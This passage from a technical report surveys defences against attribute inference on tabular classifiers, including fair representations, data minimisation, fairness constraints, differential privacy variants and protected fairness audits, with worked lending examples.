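Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the medical task by four points and the attacker's accuracy by only half a point. The mutual-information penalty was better on both counts but still left a substantial leak. Song and Shmatikov note that earlier work had reported much less leakage after adversarial training, but had measured it with logistic regression, a weaker model than the adversary used in training.

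Increasing the weight on hiding S didn't reliably help either. In some of their image and text experiments, it reduced the main task's accuracy while barely affecting the attacker's, and in others it made the attacker more accurate. They suggest that an adversary with too much weight may overpower the rest of the training.

Adversarial training also requires examples labelled with S. In another experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so the training data had no variation in race for an adversary to learn from. On new faces, an attacker could still infer race from the classifiers' internal layers about 61% to 62% of the time, almost the same as after training on all races. An organisation that records marital status for only one kind of customer would have a similar problem.

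Some companies promise instead that nobody can reconstruct the original row from its representation. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) describes one such system, from Integrated Quantum Technologies, that compresses each record into a few numbers chosen to help with the prediction. Preventing reconstruction is useful, but it isn't enough to hide S. If a code gives only an applicant's zone, nobody can reconstruct the address from it, but the colleague can still guess the group with 70% accuracy.

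### Representations with a guaranteed limit

A sufficiently simple representation makes it possible to prove that every attack will fail, which testing individual attacks cannot do. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. An attacker who sees only the representation cannot tell people in the same cell apart, so the balanced accuracy of the best attack depends only on how the two groups are spread across the cells, as with soft scores.

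Jovanović and colleagues build the tree by looking for splits that separate people by outcome but keep the groups mixed within each cell. They then use held-out data to count the members of each group in each cell, and add margins for sampling error. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence for any classifier or attack, because the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of model.

In one test, Jovanović and colleagues used health records to build a representation that hid age, which they divided into two groups. A neural network trained on this representation was 79.3% accurate and had a demographic parity gap of 26.2 points. The certificate put the largest possible gap at 39.1 points, so no attack on the representation could guess the age group with a balanced accuracy above 69.6%. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be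 as unfair as possible. Some, including some trained only for accuracy, had much larger gaps than the first network, but all stayed below the certified limit.

This answers the criticism of adversarial training, but even the most accurate tree representations were up to 1.5 points less accurate than models using the original features, and stronger protection lowered accuracy further. Trees with few cells are easy to inspect. One for predicting income across the United States had six cells, one of which held people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. The tree's parity gap between men and women was half a percentage point, and its accuracy was 75.1%.

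The certificates can also be too loose to be useful. When Jovanović and colleagues reused their health representations for five new prediction tasks, the measured gaps were at most 20 points, but the certified limits were between 48 and 73. A limit of 73 points rules out only attacks with a balanced accuracy above 86.5%. More data makes the limits tighter, and those for the whole United States were tighter than those for California alone.

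Like the earlier bounds on representations, each certificate applies only to the named attribute, in populations similar to the one the data came from.

### Asking each person for less

In the methods described so far, the organisation collects every feature and then alters the data. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, ask how many sensitive features each person needs to disclose for a trained model to reach its decision. They use "sensitive" for any feature that people might want to withhold, such as income, not just for attributes such as race.

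Their example is a loan model that approves an applicant if

1.0 × job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0

Every feature has a value between −1 and 1. The lender knows the applicant's job but not their location or income. It can calculate the lowest and highest scores that the missing values allow, and stop asking questions once both lead to the same decision.

| Applicant | What the lender knows | Possible scores | What happens |
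|---|---|---|---|
| A | Job = 1.0 | 0 to 2.0 | Approve without asking anything |
| B | Job = −0.9 | −1.9 to 0.1 | Ask for location |
| B | Job = −0.9, location = 1.0 | −1.9 to −0.9 | Refuse without asking for income |

When there are many features, the order of the questions matters. Tran and Fioretto's algorithm, MinDRel, uses the features already disclosed to estimate the likely values of the others, then requests the one that should leave the least uncertainty about the decision. The lender can require certainty before stopping, as in the example, or accept a small chance that the undisclosed features would have changed the decision.

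In tests on standard tabular datasets, MinDRel greatly reduced the number of sensitive features people were asked to disclose. With a logistic regression on bank data and seven sensitive features, most people had to disclose fewer than two if the lender accepted a small chance of error. For neural networks, MinDRel can check only a sample of possible values, so it can't guarantee the same decision as full disclosure. Even so, people could withhold more than half of their sensitive features, and up to 90% on some datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

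These figures count only the features that people disclose and leave out anything that could be inferred from them. Applicant B never states an income, but someone may be able to guess it accurately from B's job and location. MinDRel uses the same kind of inference when selecting the next question.

The method also doesn't reduce leakage from the decisions. If the lender uses a linear model and requires certainty, every applicant gets the same decision as before, so approval rates in the two groups don't change and the colleague's guess is just as accurate. However, the lender holds fewer facts that employees could misuse or thieves could steal.

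Later work confirms that using less data doesn't necessarily reveal less. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Tran, Shokri, Fioretto and colleagues (2024) examined training data instead of the questions asked at prediction time. They deleted different entries for different people from a table of 11,162 bank customers. A model trained on less than a fifth of the entries was only two points less accurate than one trained on the full table. But an attacker could partly reconstruct the missing values from statistics about similar people, and the risk remained significant even in the smallest versions of the table.

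When Ganesh and colleagues ran the same deletion method five times, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, no two versions shared more than about 26% of their entries. An organisation can therefore choose, from many small datasets that work about equally well for the model, one that reveals less. Ganesh and colleagues did this by giving each feature a privacy score. They made reconstruction modestly harder by favouring the deletion of features that were strongly correlated with others. To make people harder to identify, they favoured deleting features with many distinct values, which cut the risk of identification by more than half on a dataset of handwritten digits, with no further loss of accuracy. A lender worried about race could instead score each feature by how much it reveals about race, alone and in combination with the features it plans to keep.

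Replacing exact values with ranges, such as "aged 30 to 39", is another way to collect less data. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) tests how well attackers can recover personal attributes from such records, and warns against minimising the same data in several different ways. An attacker who obtained all the versions made fewer errors than one who had any single version. If one file lists a person's age as 30 to 39 and another lists it as 35 to 44, the person must be 35 to 39. A lender that shares data with several partners should therefore use the same ranges for all of them.

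## Training the classifier to reveal less

A lender can also leave its data as they are and change how the classifier learns from them. This limits only what that classifier reveals, because anyone who trains another model on the same table can still use all the proxies. However, the lender keeps every feature and can focus the protection on the output that people will see.

### Fairness constraints as a privacy defence

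The best guess of someone's group from a yes-or-no decision has a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + parity gap), so if a model has no demographic parity gap, the colleague can do no better than chance. Fairness researchers had already developed ways to train such models, and Aalmoes and colleagues tested two of them, exponentiated gradient and adversarial debiasing, as privacy defences. Both use S during training but don't need it to classify a new applicant.

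Exponentiated gradient trains a series of classifiers under a changing penalty:

1. Train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, with a small penalty for approving one group more often than the other.
2. Measure the gap in approval rates. If it is too large, multiply the penalty.
3. Train another classifier under the new penalty. Repeat this many times and save all the classifiers.
4. For each new applicant, pick one of the saved classifiers at random, with probabilities that make the groups' average approval rates equal.

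Choosing at random between saved classifiers can remove much of the parity gap. Suppose one saved classifier in the two-zone town approves everyone in zone A and nobody in zone B, and another does the opposite. Each has a parity gap of 40 points, but in opposite directions. If the lender picks one at random for each applicant, with equal probability, everyone has a 50% chance of approval and the gap disappears. The lender must keep its choice secret, because anyone who knew which classifier it had used could guess the applicant's group from the decision with 70% accuracy.

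The lender should also draw only once for each applicant. Anyone able to submit the same application many times could count the approvals and estimate the applicant's chance of approval, which is a soft score. In the earlier example with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both groups averaged 0.5. If those scores were chances of approval, a single decision would reveal nothing about group, but someone who knew an applicant's chance could guess the group with 70% balanced accuracy.

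In Aalmoes and colleagues' tests, exponentiated gradient with a demographic parity constraint reduced the accuracy of the attack on decisions to about 50%, the level of random guessing. The target model's accuracy fell by 15% on the census data and by 5% on MEPS.

The accuracy loss on the census data looks larger than protection requires. If Aalmoes and colleagues' network started near the 84% accuracy of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network, losing 15% would have made it less accurate than answering "no" for everybody, which also has no parity gap. Zhao and Gordon removed most of the gap between men and women while adding less than one point of error. A lender that sees a similar loss should try another training method before concluding that privacy requires it.

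Scores can reveal group membership even when approval rates are equal. A lender that releases scores therefore needs them to have the same distribution in both groups. Adversarial debiasing, which applies adversarial training to a model's outputs, aims for this. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that no attack on the score can exceed 50% balanced accuracy if and only if the score is independent of S.

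Training may not reach that point, so Aalmoes and colleagues attacked the finished models with AdaptAIA, their attack with a tuned threshold. The attack's balanced accuracy was close to 50% on every dataset, although the target models again became significantly less accurate. Both defences also worked when they trained the target model on data from Alabama and gave the attacker data from other states.

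These results are better than those for learned representations. There, Elazar and Goldberg, and Song and Shmatikov, found that a new attacker could recover much of what adversarial training was supposed to hide. One likely reason for the difference is that a score is a single number, so it can carry less information that the adversary fails to detect.

### Why equalised odds is not enough

Exponentiated gradient can also enforce equalised odds, but the parity gap is then still the outcome gap multiplied by |t − f|, the difference between the true and false positive rates. The best guess of S from a decision therefore has a balanced accuracy of

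½(1 + outcome gap × |t − f|)

Aalmoes and colleagues prove that this falls to 50% only if the true outcome is unrelated to S or the model's decisions are unrelated to the true outcome. A model that met the second condition would be useless, and the first did not hold in their data, where the outcome gaps for race and sex ranged from 5 to 27 points across the census, COMPAS and MEPS tables.

Suppose an income model for Adult flags 70% of high earners and 10% of everyone else, with the same rates for men and women. The outcome gap is 19.7 points, so the parity gap is 19.7 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 11.8 points, and the colleague can guess sex with a balanced accuracy of 55.9%. Making the model more accurate increases |t − f| and therefore the leak. Equalised odds may still be the right goal for fairness, but a lender that wants to hide S from the colleague has to constrain the approval rates.

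### What an attacker can learn from fairness

*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry et al., 2023) showed that knowing a model is fair can help an attacker reconstruct S. The attacker starts with rough guesses, perhaps from proxies, and adjusts them to fit the fairness constraint.

Suppose a model approves 100 of the 200 people in its training data. The attacker has guessed that 60 of the approved people and 40 of the refused people belong to group 1. If the model approves both groups at the same rate, group 1 must make up the same share of approved and refused people. At least 20 of the attacker's guesses are therefore wrong, and the attacker can change the 20 that seem least certain.

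Aalmoes and colleagues respond that this attack requires knowledge of the fairness method, which organisations are unlikely to reveal. This offers little protection to a lender that advertises its fairness or publishes its approval rates. The attack also works on an unfair model. If the lender announced that it approved 62% of group 1 and 38% of group 0, the attacker could adjust the guesses to match those rates. Knowing the size of the gap helps the attacker, whether or not the gap is zero. The attacker also needs a way to make the initial guesses, so the neighbour poses a greater risk than the colleague.

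Tian and colleagues found that an attacker can learn more by comparing a fair model's outputs with those of an ordinary model for the same task. Suppose the lender's new model lowers every score in zone A by 0.1 and raises every score in zone B by 0.1. A score of 0.6 may be common in both zones, but someone who knows that the applicant scored 0.5 under the old model can tell that the applicant lives in zone B, and can guess the group with 70% accuracy. A lender that introduces a fair model should therefore stop outsiders from using the old one.

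Fairness training can also make it easier to tell whose records a model was trained on. Aalmoes et al. cite a finding by Chang and Shokri that fairness algorithms increase overfitting, which makes membership attacks more successful, especially against minority groups. Equal approval rates hide S from the colleague, but the people in the training data need a different defence.

### What differential privacy does during training

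Differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of any one record. A common way to apply it to a classifier is to add noise each time the model updates its weights:

1. Take a batch of records and calculate how each one would change the weights.
2. Shrink any record's contribution that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Add the contributions together, add random noise, and update the weights with the result.

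The noise has to be large compared with one person's contribution, but it can be small compared with the combined contributions of thousands. If zone A's residents repay more often, a differentially private model can still learn this and approve more of them, which leaves a parity gap for the colleague to use. A lender could add enough noise to hide the pattern, but the model could then no longer learn from it. The same loss of information made the private warfarin models dangerous at small privacy budgets.

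Differential privacy is better suited to models that memorise individuals, as the decision tree trained on steak preferences probably did. It makes memorisation harder by limiting each person's influence on the model.

A private tabular foundation model from October 2026 offers the same kind of protection. A tabular foundation model is trained on many tables in advance, so it can make predictions for a new table without being trained from scratch. The private version protects membership (whether a particular person's record is in the data), but it does not stop anyone from inferring race or gender from correlated features.

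### Differential privacy that takes correlation into account

Ordinary differential privacy gives every column the same protection. *Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM* (2026) proposes a relaxed version, CorrDP, for tables where only some features are sensitive. CorrDP uses less noise for the less sensitive features, but still enough to limit what they reveal about the sensitive ones.

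The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's sensitive features or in that person's other features, but not in both. For any set R of possible results, a procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^(ε/d) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

Here d measures how much the change matters for the sensitive features. If a sensitive feature changes, d is 1 and the guarantee is the ordinary one. If another feature changes, d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the sensitive features given its old and new values. A feature unrelated to any sensitive feature has a d of 0 and gets no protection.

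In the two-zone town, suppose group is sensitive and zone is not. Group 1 makes up 70% of zone A and 30% of zone B, so changing someone's zone gives d = 0.4. Ignoring δ, with ε = 1, changing a person's group can make any result at most e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The budget for changing their zone is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so that change can make a result up to e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 times as likely.

During training, the method adds the usual noise to the weights for sensitive features and less to the others. For each other feature, it multiplies the usual noise variance by the feature's distance or by the square of the share of features that are sensitive, whichever is larger. The zone's distance is 0.4 and the squared share is (1/2)² = 0.25, so the variance falls to 40% of the usual level. The proof requires each weight to depend mainly on its own feature, as it can in a linear or logistic regression. In a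 neural network, the noise reduction applies only to the first layer.

The theoretical benefit is largest when a table has many features but few sensitive ones. If 10 of 100 features are sensitive and the rest are only weakly related to them, the bound on the loss caused by privacy shrinks by a factor of about √(100/10) = 3.2.

In tests on four real datasets, CorrDP generally gave better predictions than ordinary differentially private training with the same ε. On Adult, with ε between 0.2 and 0.5, its accuracy was less than 4% below the 83% of a model without privacy.

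That experiment classed age, education, working hours, marital status and relationship as sensitive, and put race and gender among the features that needed less protection, so its result does not show that CorrDP protects race or gender. The credit card experiment likewise treated sex, age and marital status as less sensitive than payment records. A lender worried about race would have to class it as sensitive, and could lose some of the gain in accuracy.

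CorrDP also needs an estimate of each feature's distance. If the estimate is too low, the method would add too little noise, so it includes a safety margin. The estimate can take a lot of computation for tables with many features. Even with a perfect estimate, CorrDP is never stronger than ordinary differential privacy at the same ε. It limits what one person's record reveals through that person's own proxies, but a model can still learn that most people in zone A belong to group 1.

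*Dependency Triad* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier stage, when an organisation collects randomised answers under local differential privacy. It examines how much a randomised answer about one attribute reveals about another.

Suppose people in the two-zone town report their zone with a privacy budget of ε = 1, by telling the truth 73% of the time and naming the other zone otherwise. People in group 1 then report zone A 59% of the time, compared with 41% for group 0. A report of zone A is 1.45 times as likely from someone in group 1, so it leaks ln 1.45 = 0.37 about group, on the same scale as ε. If the survey also asks for the group itself with a budget of 1, the total leakage about group can reach 1.37, even though each question meets its own limit of 1.

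Exact calculations of this leakage require the full relationship between the two attributes, which the organisation may not know before it collects the data. Jayawardana and colleagues summarise the relationship in three numbers:

- α is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of having the same value. It matters most when there is little noise.
- β captures the strength of the relationship when there is a lot of noise.
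- δ covers values that occur in one group and never in another, for which the ratio would be infinite.

When δ is zero, the leakage is at most

ln[(e^α − 1 + e^(α+ε)(e^β − 1)) / (e^ε(e^β − 1) + e^β(e^α − 1))]

For the two zones, α and β are both ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the formula gives the exact answer of 0.37. With more possible values, the formula can overstate the leakage, but Jayawardana and colleagues prove that it never understates it. The organisation can also specify how wrong its probability estimates might be and adjust the three numbers so that the guarantee still holds.

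The paper's example is a household income survey that starts in a few US states. The organisation could use the first results to estimate how attributes are related, then set the privacy budgets for the remaining states. The method helps decide how much noise to add to each answer. It does not train a classifier, and it can't help a lender that already holds everyone's exact answers.

### Penalising information about S

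Mutual information regularisation works on the model's outputs directly. Wang, Zhang and Jia proposed it in 2021 as a defence against attacks that reconstruct private inputs. To protect S, the model learns to minimise

prediction error + λ × mutual information between S and the output

For each batch of records, the training procedure estimates how much the model reveals about S, multiplies that estimate by λ, adds the result to the prediction loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. In a neural network, the estimate comes from an internal layer. Adversarial debiasing has a similar aim, but it uses a second model trained to predict S instead of a direct estimate of the information.

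The method is sensitive to the choice of λ. Kabir and colleagues (2025) tried values from 0.001 to 0.4 on a sample of Census-19 in which marital status was more strongly correlated with income among men than among women. They wanted a value that would make attacks equally successful on both sexes, but only high values reduced the difference, and these made the model much less accurate. Applying the penalty only to the more exposed group helped slightly against the confidence-based attack, but not against the label-only attack.

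In 2026, Kabir and colleagues tried penalising only the records that seemed most exposed. They set λ to 0.5 because lower values did not stop the attacks. The attacks' accuracy fell to about 50%, but the penalty protected S by removing almost all of the models' predictive ability. The target model's accuracy also fell to about 50% on Census-19 and Texas-100X. On Adult its accuracy was 75.7%, about the same as always answering "no".

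Song and Shmatikov's better results on their patient table suggest that such a penalty can help, but a lender can't assume that a suitable λ exists for its own data.

### BCorr: making groups equally exposed

The query attacks on models that take S as an input work best where S is strongly correlated with the outcome. BCorr, short for balanced correlation, changes the training data so that this correlation is the same in every group. It has four steps:

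1. Choose a feature that divides people into groups, such as sex or state.
2. Calculate the correlation between S and the outcome in each group, and find the weakest.
3. Remove records from the other groups until their correlations match it.
4. Train the model on the remaining records.

Suppose marital status is S and a table contains 1,000 men. Half are married, half are high earners, and the correlation is 0.4. Then 700 of them fit the usual pattern, in which married men are high earners and single men are not. If the correlation among women is 0.1, BCorr has to reduce the share of men who fit the pattern from 70% to 55% to match it. It can do this by keeping all 300 men who do not fit and a random 367 of those who do, which leaves 667 men.

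Kabir and colleagues compared BCorr with exponentiated gradient under an equalised odds constraint. The table shows their results for men and women in Census-19. The attack gap is the difference in the attack's accuracy between the two sexes.

| Defence | Attack gap, confidence-based | Attack gap, label-only | Model accuracy, men | Model accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 15.0 points | 73.2% | 78.2% |
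| BCorr | 2.1 points | 3.6 points | 73.9% | 77.9% |
| Equalised odds | 11.5 points | 11.9 points | 70.7% | 70.3% |

BCorr removed most of the difference between the sexes with almost no change in the model's accuracy, despite using only two-thirds of the training data. Equalised odds barely helped, which is unsurprising because it balances the model's errors, not the attacker's.

BCorr closed the gap between the most and least exposed groups less completely when there were more groups. Across the 51 groups in the state column, it reduced the gap from 22.9 to 10.9 points for the confidence-based attack. The attack's accuracy on the most exposed group fell from 73.8% to 62.9%.

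The method evens out the risk across groups but doesn't necessarily make it low. If the weakest correlation in any group were 0.4, BCorr would leave every group at 0.4, and someone who knew a person's outcome could still guess S with about 70% accuracy when the outcome and S are each evenly split. Balancing the risk by one feature may also leave it uneven by another. Kabir and colleagues argue that the features often overlap, so that if women are more exposed because many are nurses, balancing by occupation should also protect women. A lender can check this by repeating the attack for each feature it cares about.

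### VESL: balancing individual records

VESL, from the 2026 study by Kabir and colleagues, works with individual records instead of groups. It uses neighbourhood similarity, the share of similar people with the same value of S, to pick out the exposed records, and then trains a collection of models on balanced data:

1. For each value of S, separate the exposed records from the others.
2. Split the larger of these two sets into five equal parts. Match each part with the same number of records from the smaller set, using some records more than once.
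3. Combine the parts for the different values of S into five training sets, and train a model on each from the same starting weights.
4. Average the five models' weights to make one combined model.
5. Repeat the process with different random splits until there are five combined models.
6. Answer each query by a majority vote of the combined models, or by picking one at random.

For example, if 17,500 of 25,000 married people are exposed, VESL splits them into five parts of 3,500. It then gives each part another 3,500 people, drawn from the 7,500 married people who are not exposed. In Census-19, the exposed people are mostly those whose marital status and income follow the usual pattern, so the balancing removes most of the link between the two.

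The resulting models respond much less when an attacker changes only a person's marital status. With random selection, this change shifted the model's confidence in the true outcome by less than 0.001 for about 60% of the training records in Census-19.

The table shows the results for the version that uses majority voting. S is marital status in Census-19 and Adult, and sex in Texas-100X.

| | Census-19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
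|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack, no defence | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Label-only attack, VESL | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Imputation without the model | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Model accuracy, no defence | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Model accuracy, VESL | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| Model accuracy, S removed from the inputs | 78.5% | 82.0% | 76.6% |

On Census-19, VESL reduced the attack's accuracy from 69.8% to 35.1%. But the attribute has only two values, so an attacker who swapped every "married" and "single" guess would be right 64.9% of the time. The attack's useful accuracy therefore fell only from 69.8% to 64.9%, while the target model's own accuracy fell from 79.4% to 76.4%.

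An attacker has to know to flip the guesses, but could easily discover this by testing them on a few people whose marital status is already known. Among 50 such people, only about 18 of the guesses would be right, compared with 25 from tossing a coin. The low score may mean that VESL overcorrected and taught the model the opposite of the usual relationship between marriage and income.

Kabir and colleagues point out that even the flipped attack, at 65.8%, does slightly worse than imputation. This supports their claim that the protected model gives the attacker no advantage over someone with auxiliary data. But in this sample, anyone who knows a person's income category and how income usually relates to marital status can guess that person's marital status with about 70% accuracy. VESL can make the model a poor source of that pattern, but it can't stop an attacker who already knows the pattern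 from using it.

The protection also varies between attacks. On Census-19, VESL reduced the accuracy of the attack by Yeom and colleagues only from 64.4% to 64.0%, about the same as the imputation baseline for that test. The best result in the table is for Texas-100X, where the label-only attack's accuracy fell by 15 points to well below imputation, and flipping the guesses would not help the attacker.

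Removing S from the inputs is a simpler defence that also stops the query attacks, and it preserved more accuracy than VESL on all three tables. Kabir and colleagues argue that removing S is not always feasible and that VESL lets the model keep learning from it. In these experiments, however, whatever the model learned from S did not make up for the accuracy VESL lost.

VESL did reduce what the model's decisions reveal to someone who sees only those decisions. On Census-19, the demographic parity gap fell from 48.4 to 20.6 points, which lowers the balanced accuracy of the colleague's best guess of marital status from 74% to 60%. A lender choosing between VESL and removing the column would also need to measure the parity gap of a model trained without S.

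## Limiting what is released and testing the protected model again

A lender can also reduce leakage by releasing less of its model's output, which requires no retraining. Most applicants only need to know whether they got the loan, so the lender can withhold their scores. The lender calculates each decision from a score, so the decision can't reveal more about S than the score does.

### Decisions, rounded scores and randomised answers

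Replacing scores with decisions works less well if outsiders can collect several decisions about the same person. The earlier model gives scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and group 1 is more likely to score 0.5. Suppose the lender approves small loans above 0.3 and large loans above 0.7. The colleague can guess an applicant's group with a balanced accuracy of 60% from either decision alone. Somebody who learns both decisions can work out the applicant's score and guess the group with 70% accuracy, the same as if the lender had published the score.

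Rounding makes the attack less accurate only if it merges neighbouring scores that suggest different groups. In the same model, reporting both 0.5 and 0.9 as "high" lowers the best attack from 70% to 60%, because a score of 0.5 suggests group 1 and a score of 0.9 suggests group 0. Merging two scores that are both more common in group 1 leaves the attack as accurate as before. Rounding to one decimal place does not affect the attack in this model. A lender should therefore check how common each score is in each group before choosing score bands to publish.

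Rounding also doesn't stop label-only attacks, such as Mehnaz and colleagues', which use only the predicted category. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found the same weakness in defences meant to hide whether a person's record was in the training data. Disguising the confidence scores stopped attacks that relied on them, but had little or no effect on label-only attacks.

The lender could instead randomise its decisions, releasing the model's real decision with probability p and the opposite one otherwise. This multiplies the parity gap by 2p − 1. With p at 90%, the two-zone town's gap falls from 24 to 19.2 points, and the accuracy of the colleague's best guess falls from 62% to 59.6%. Lowering that accuracy to 55% would require a p of about 71%, so 29% of applicants would get the opposite of the model's decision. A fairness constraint usually reduces the accuracy of lending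 decisions less because it can change mainly the close calls, while random flips also refuse some of the safest borrowers.

Shortening explanations can help too, but leaving out the revealing feature may not be enough. In the earlier example, everyone starts at 0.5, then gains or loses 0.2 for their zone and 0.2 for whether they have a steady job. If an applicant's score is 0.5 and the explanation shows only that the job added 0.2, the zone must have subtracted 0.2. The lender would have to withhold the score as well, or report the zone and the job as one combined figure. Allana and colleagues found little research on protecting explanations from attribute inference. One method they describe alters the mapping from features to decisions to keep a reader's confidence about a sensitive attribute below a set limit.

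### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

When a model takes age as an input, the neighbour can work out which ages would have led to the same decision. For example, if a clinic's model would recommend a treatment to someone with the patient's other features only if they were 50 or older, a recommendation shows that the patient is at least 50.

*Robust Privacy* proposes a way to widen the range of ages that fit a decision:

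1. Make many copies of the person's record and add random noise to the features in each copy.
2. Run all the copies through the model and release the most common answer.
3. Use the size of the majority to calculate a radius, R, within which no change to the original record would alter the released answer.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the amount of noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose the clinic adds noise only to age, with a σ of 10 years. About 90% of a 63-year-old's copies are then 50 or older and get "yes". This gives R = 5 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 12.8 years, so anyone aged about 50 to 76 with the same other features would get the same answer.

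The clinic can test only a limited number of copies, so the radius it calculates may be wrong, with a probability of at most α. Suppose an attacker has to tell a person's record from another one within the radius, and both are equally likely beforehand. *Robust Privacy* proves that seeing the answer raises the attacker's chance of being right by at most α/2, so from 50% to at most 50.5% when α is 1%. The guarantee limits only what the attacker learns from the answer, so an attacker who can already guess the person's age from other features can still do so.

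The experiment used 100,000 medical insurance records and a model that predicted which patients were high-risk. The attacker knew everything about a patient except age and saw that the model had predicted "high-risk". The attacker then queried the model with different ages to find the youngest that still got that prediction, and measured the range from that age to 60. The results below are for 5,000 noisy copies per query.

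| Noise (σ) | Median range of compatible ages | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.50 years | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| 1.0 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

An extra six and a half years is a modest gain for a loss of almost 16 points of accuracy, especially since always answering "not high-risk" would be right 63% of the time. The range also gives every age in it equal weight, although an attacker who knows the patients' age distribution could guess more precisely. Using more copies improves both results but takes more computation. With the same noise and only 1,000 copies, the range was 28.37 years and the accuracy was 81.95%.

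The averaging does nothing for some models, including the clinic's simple age cut-off. If a model adds up weighted features and approves everyone above a cut-off, the noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the most common answer is the one the model would have given without noise. A lender that uses logistic regression would therefore gain no privacy from this method. The experiment used a collection of decision trees, whose answers can change more irregularly from one age to the next.

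The method suits numerical attributes such as age better than race or gender. A 45-year-old can be hidden among people aged 40 to 50, but a yes-or-no attribute has no nearby values. Either the radius covers both values, so the answer doesn't depend on that person's S, or the guarantee doesn't protect S. Deleting the S column also makes every answer independent of S, without blurring the other features.

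Small groups make this harder if the lender first divides each column by its standard deviation, as is common. The two values of a yes-or-no column are then 2 standard deviations apart when the groups are equal in size, but 3.3 apart when one group is 10% of the population, so covering both values would take more noise. Even with that noise, the proxies would remain, and the colleague could still use any gap in approval rates.

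A model whose answers are hard to change may still leak private information in other ways. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that reconstruct faces from image classifiers when the attacker has full access to the model. The models that best resisted small malicious changes to their inputs tended to reveal more about the faces in their training data. This doesn't contradict the result for averaging, because those models became robust during training, whereas averaging is applied afterwards.

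### When a fairness audit reveals the attribute

Checking a model for fairness can itself reveal S. Some lenders hide race from the developers who build their models, and have a separate compliance team tell the developers the racial gap in approval rates. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) showed that developers can use these figures to work out individuals' race.

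In the two-zone town, with 500 applicants in each group, the compliance team would report a gap of 24 points. A developer could then change one refusal to an approval and ask again. The gap would rise to 24.2 points if that applicant belongs to group 1 and fall to 23.8 if they belong to group 0. Rounding to whole points offers little protection, because the developer can look for a model near a rounding boundary. Starting from a gap of 24.4 points, the same change would give a rounded answer of 25 for group 1 and 24 for group 0.

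Developers can also recover everyone's group at once by asking about many models and treating the answers as equations. For each model,

gap = score₁ × v₁ + score₂ × v₂ + … + scoreₙ × vₙ

where v is 1/N₁ for a person in group 1 and −1/N₀ for a person in group 0, and N₁ and N₀ are the sizes of the groups. The developers know all the scores and gaps, so they can solve for the v values. This normally takes about as many models as there are people. If one group is small, however, most of the v values are the same, and a technique called compressed sensing can find the exceptions from far fewer answers. The number required grows roughly in proportion to N₀ × log(n/N₀).

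Hamman and colleagues tested this on 100 Black and white people from the Adult data, about 10% of whom were Black. They made 40 variants of one trained income model by adding or subtracting a random amount of up to 0.1 from each person's score. The variants were 86% accurate on average, so they could have passed for ordinary candidate models. The 40 answers revealed the race of all 100 people, while 25 answers gave a balanced accuracy of 63% for inferring race. In a sample of 1,000 people, 400 answers revealed everyone's race and 300 gave a balanced accuracy of 79%.

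Developers who are told the size of the gap, but not which group does better, can still sort people into two groups, and the smaller one is often the minority. If the compliance team reports the gap only among people who repaid, developers learn nothing from the answers about those who defaulted.

The remedy that Hamman and colleagues propose is to add random noise to each answer, giving every person's S differential privacy. Moving one person to the other group changes the gap less in a large sample, so larger samples need less noise. If the smaller group is large enough, half the answers will be wrong by more than

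(6m/ε) × (1/(N₁ + 1) + 1/N₀)

where m is the number of questions and ε is the privacy budget for all of them together. For a single question about the two-zone town with ε = 1, this is 2.4 percentage points. That is enough noise to hide a 0.2-point change while still showing that the gap is large. With ten questions and the same total budget it is 24 points, as large as the gap itself, so the compliance team should limit how many models it will assess on the same people.

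In the test with 40 questions about 100 people, noise with ε = 10 cut the developers' balanced accuracy to 49%. Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 1.2 points in the answers, compared with 24 points for a standard method that ignores group sizes. With ε = 100, the reported error fell to 0.07 points, but the developers' accuracy rose to 67%. These errors are much smaller than the formula implies. With 10 Black people in the sample and ε = 100, half the answers should be wrong by more than 27 points. A compliance team should therefore calculate the noise for its own sample before relying on the published averages.

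The compliance team can also test models on people whose records the developers have never seen, although those people may be less representative of the lender's customers. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that attackers could combine published audit results with other data to learn about individuals. It proposes running audits on artificial records generated with differential privacy. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes a privacy-preserving audit that doesn't rely on repeated rounds of queries.

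Hamman and colleagues leave open how much developers could learn by combining audit answers with proxies. Developers who can already guess most people's race from other features might need fewer answers, because they would only need them to correct wrong guesses.

### Testing the protected model again

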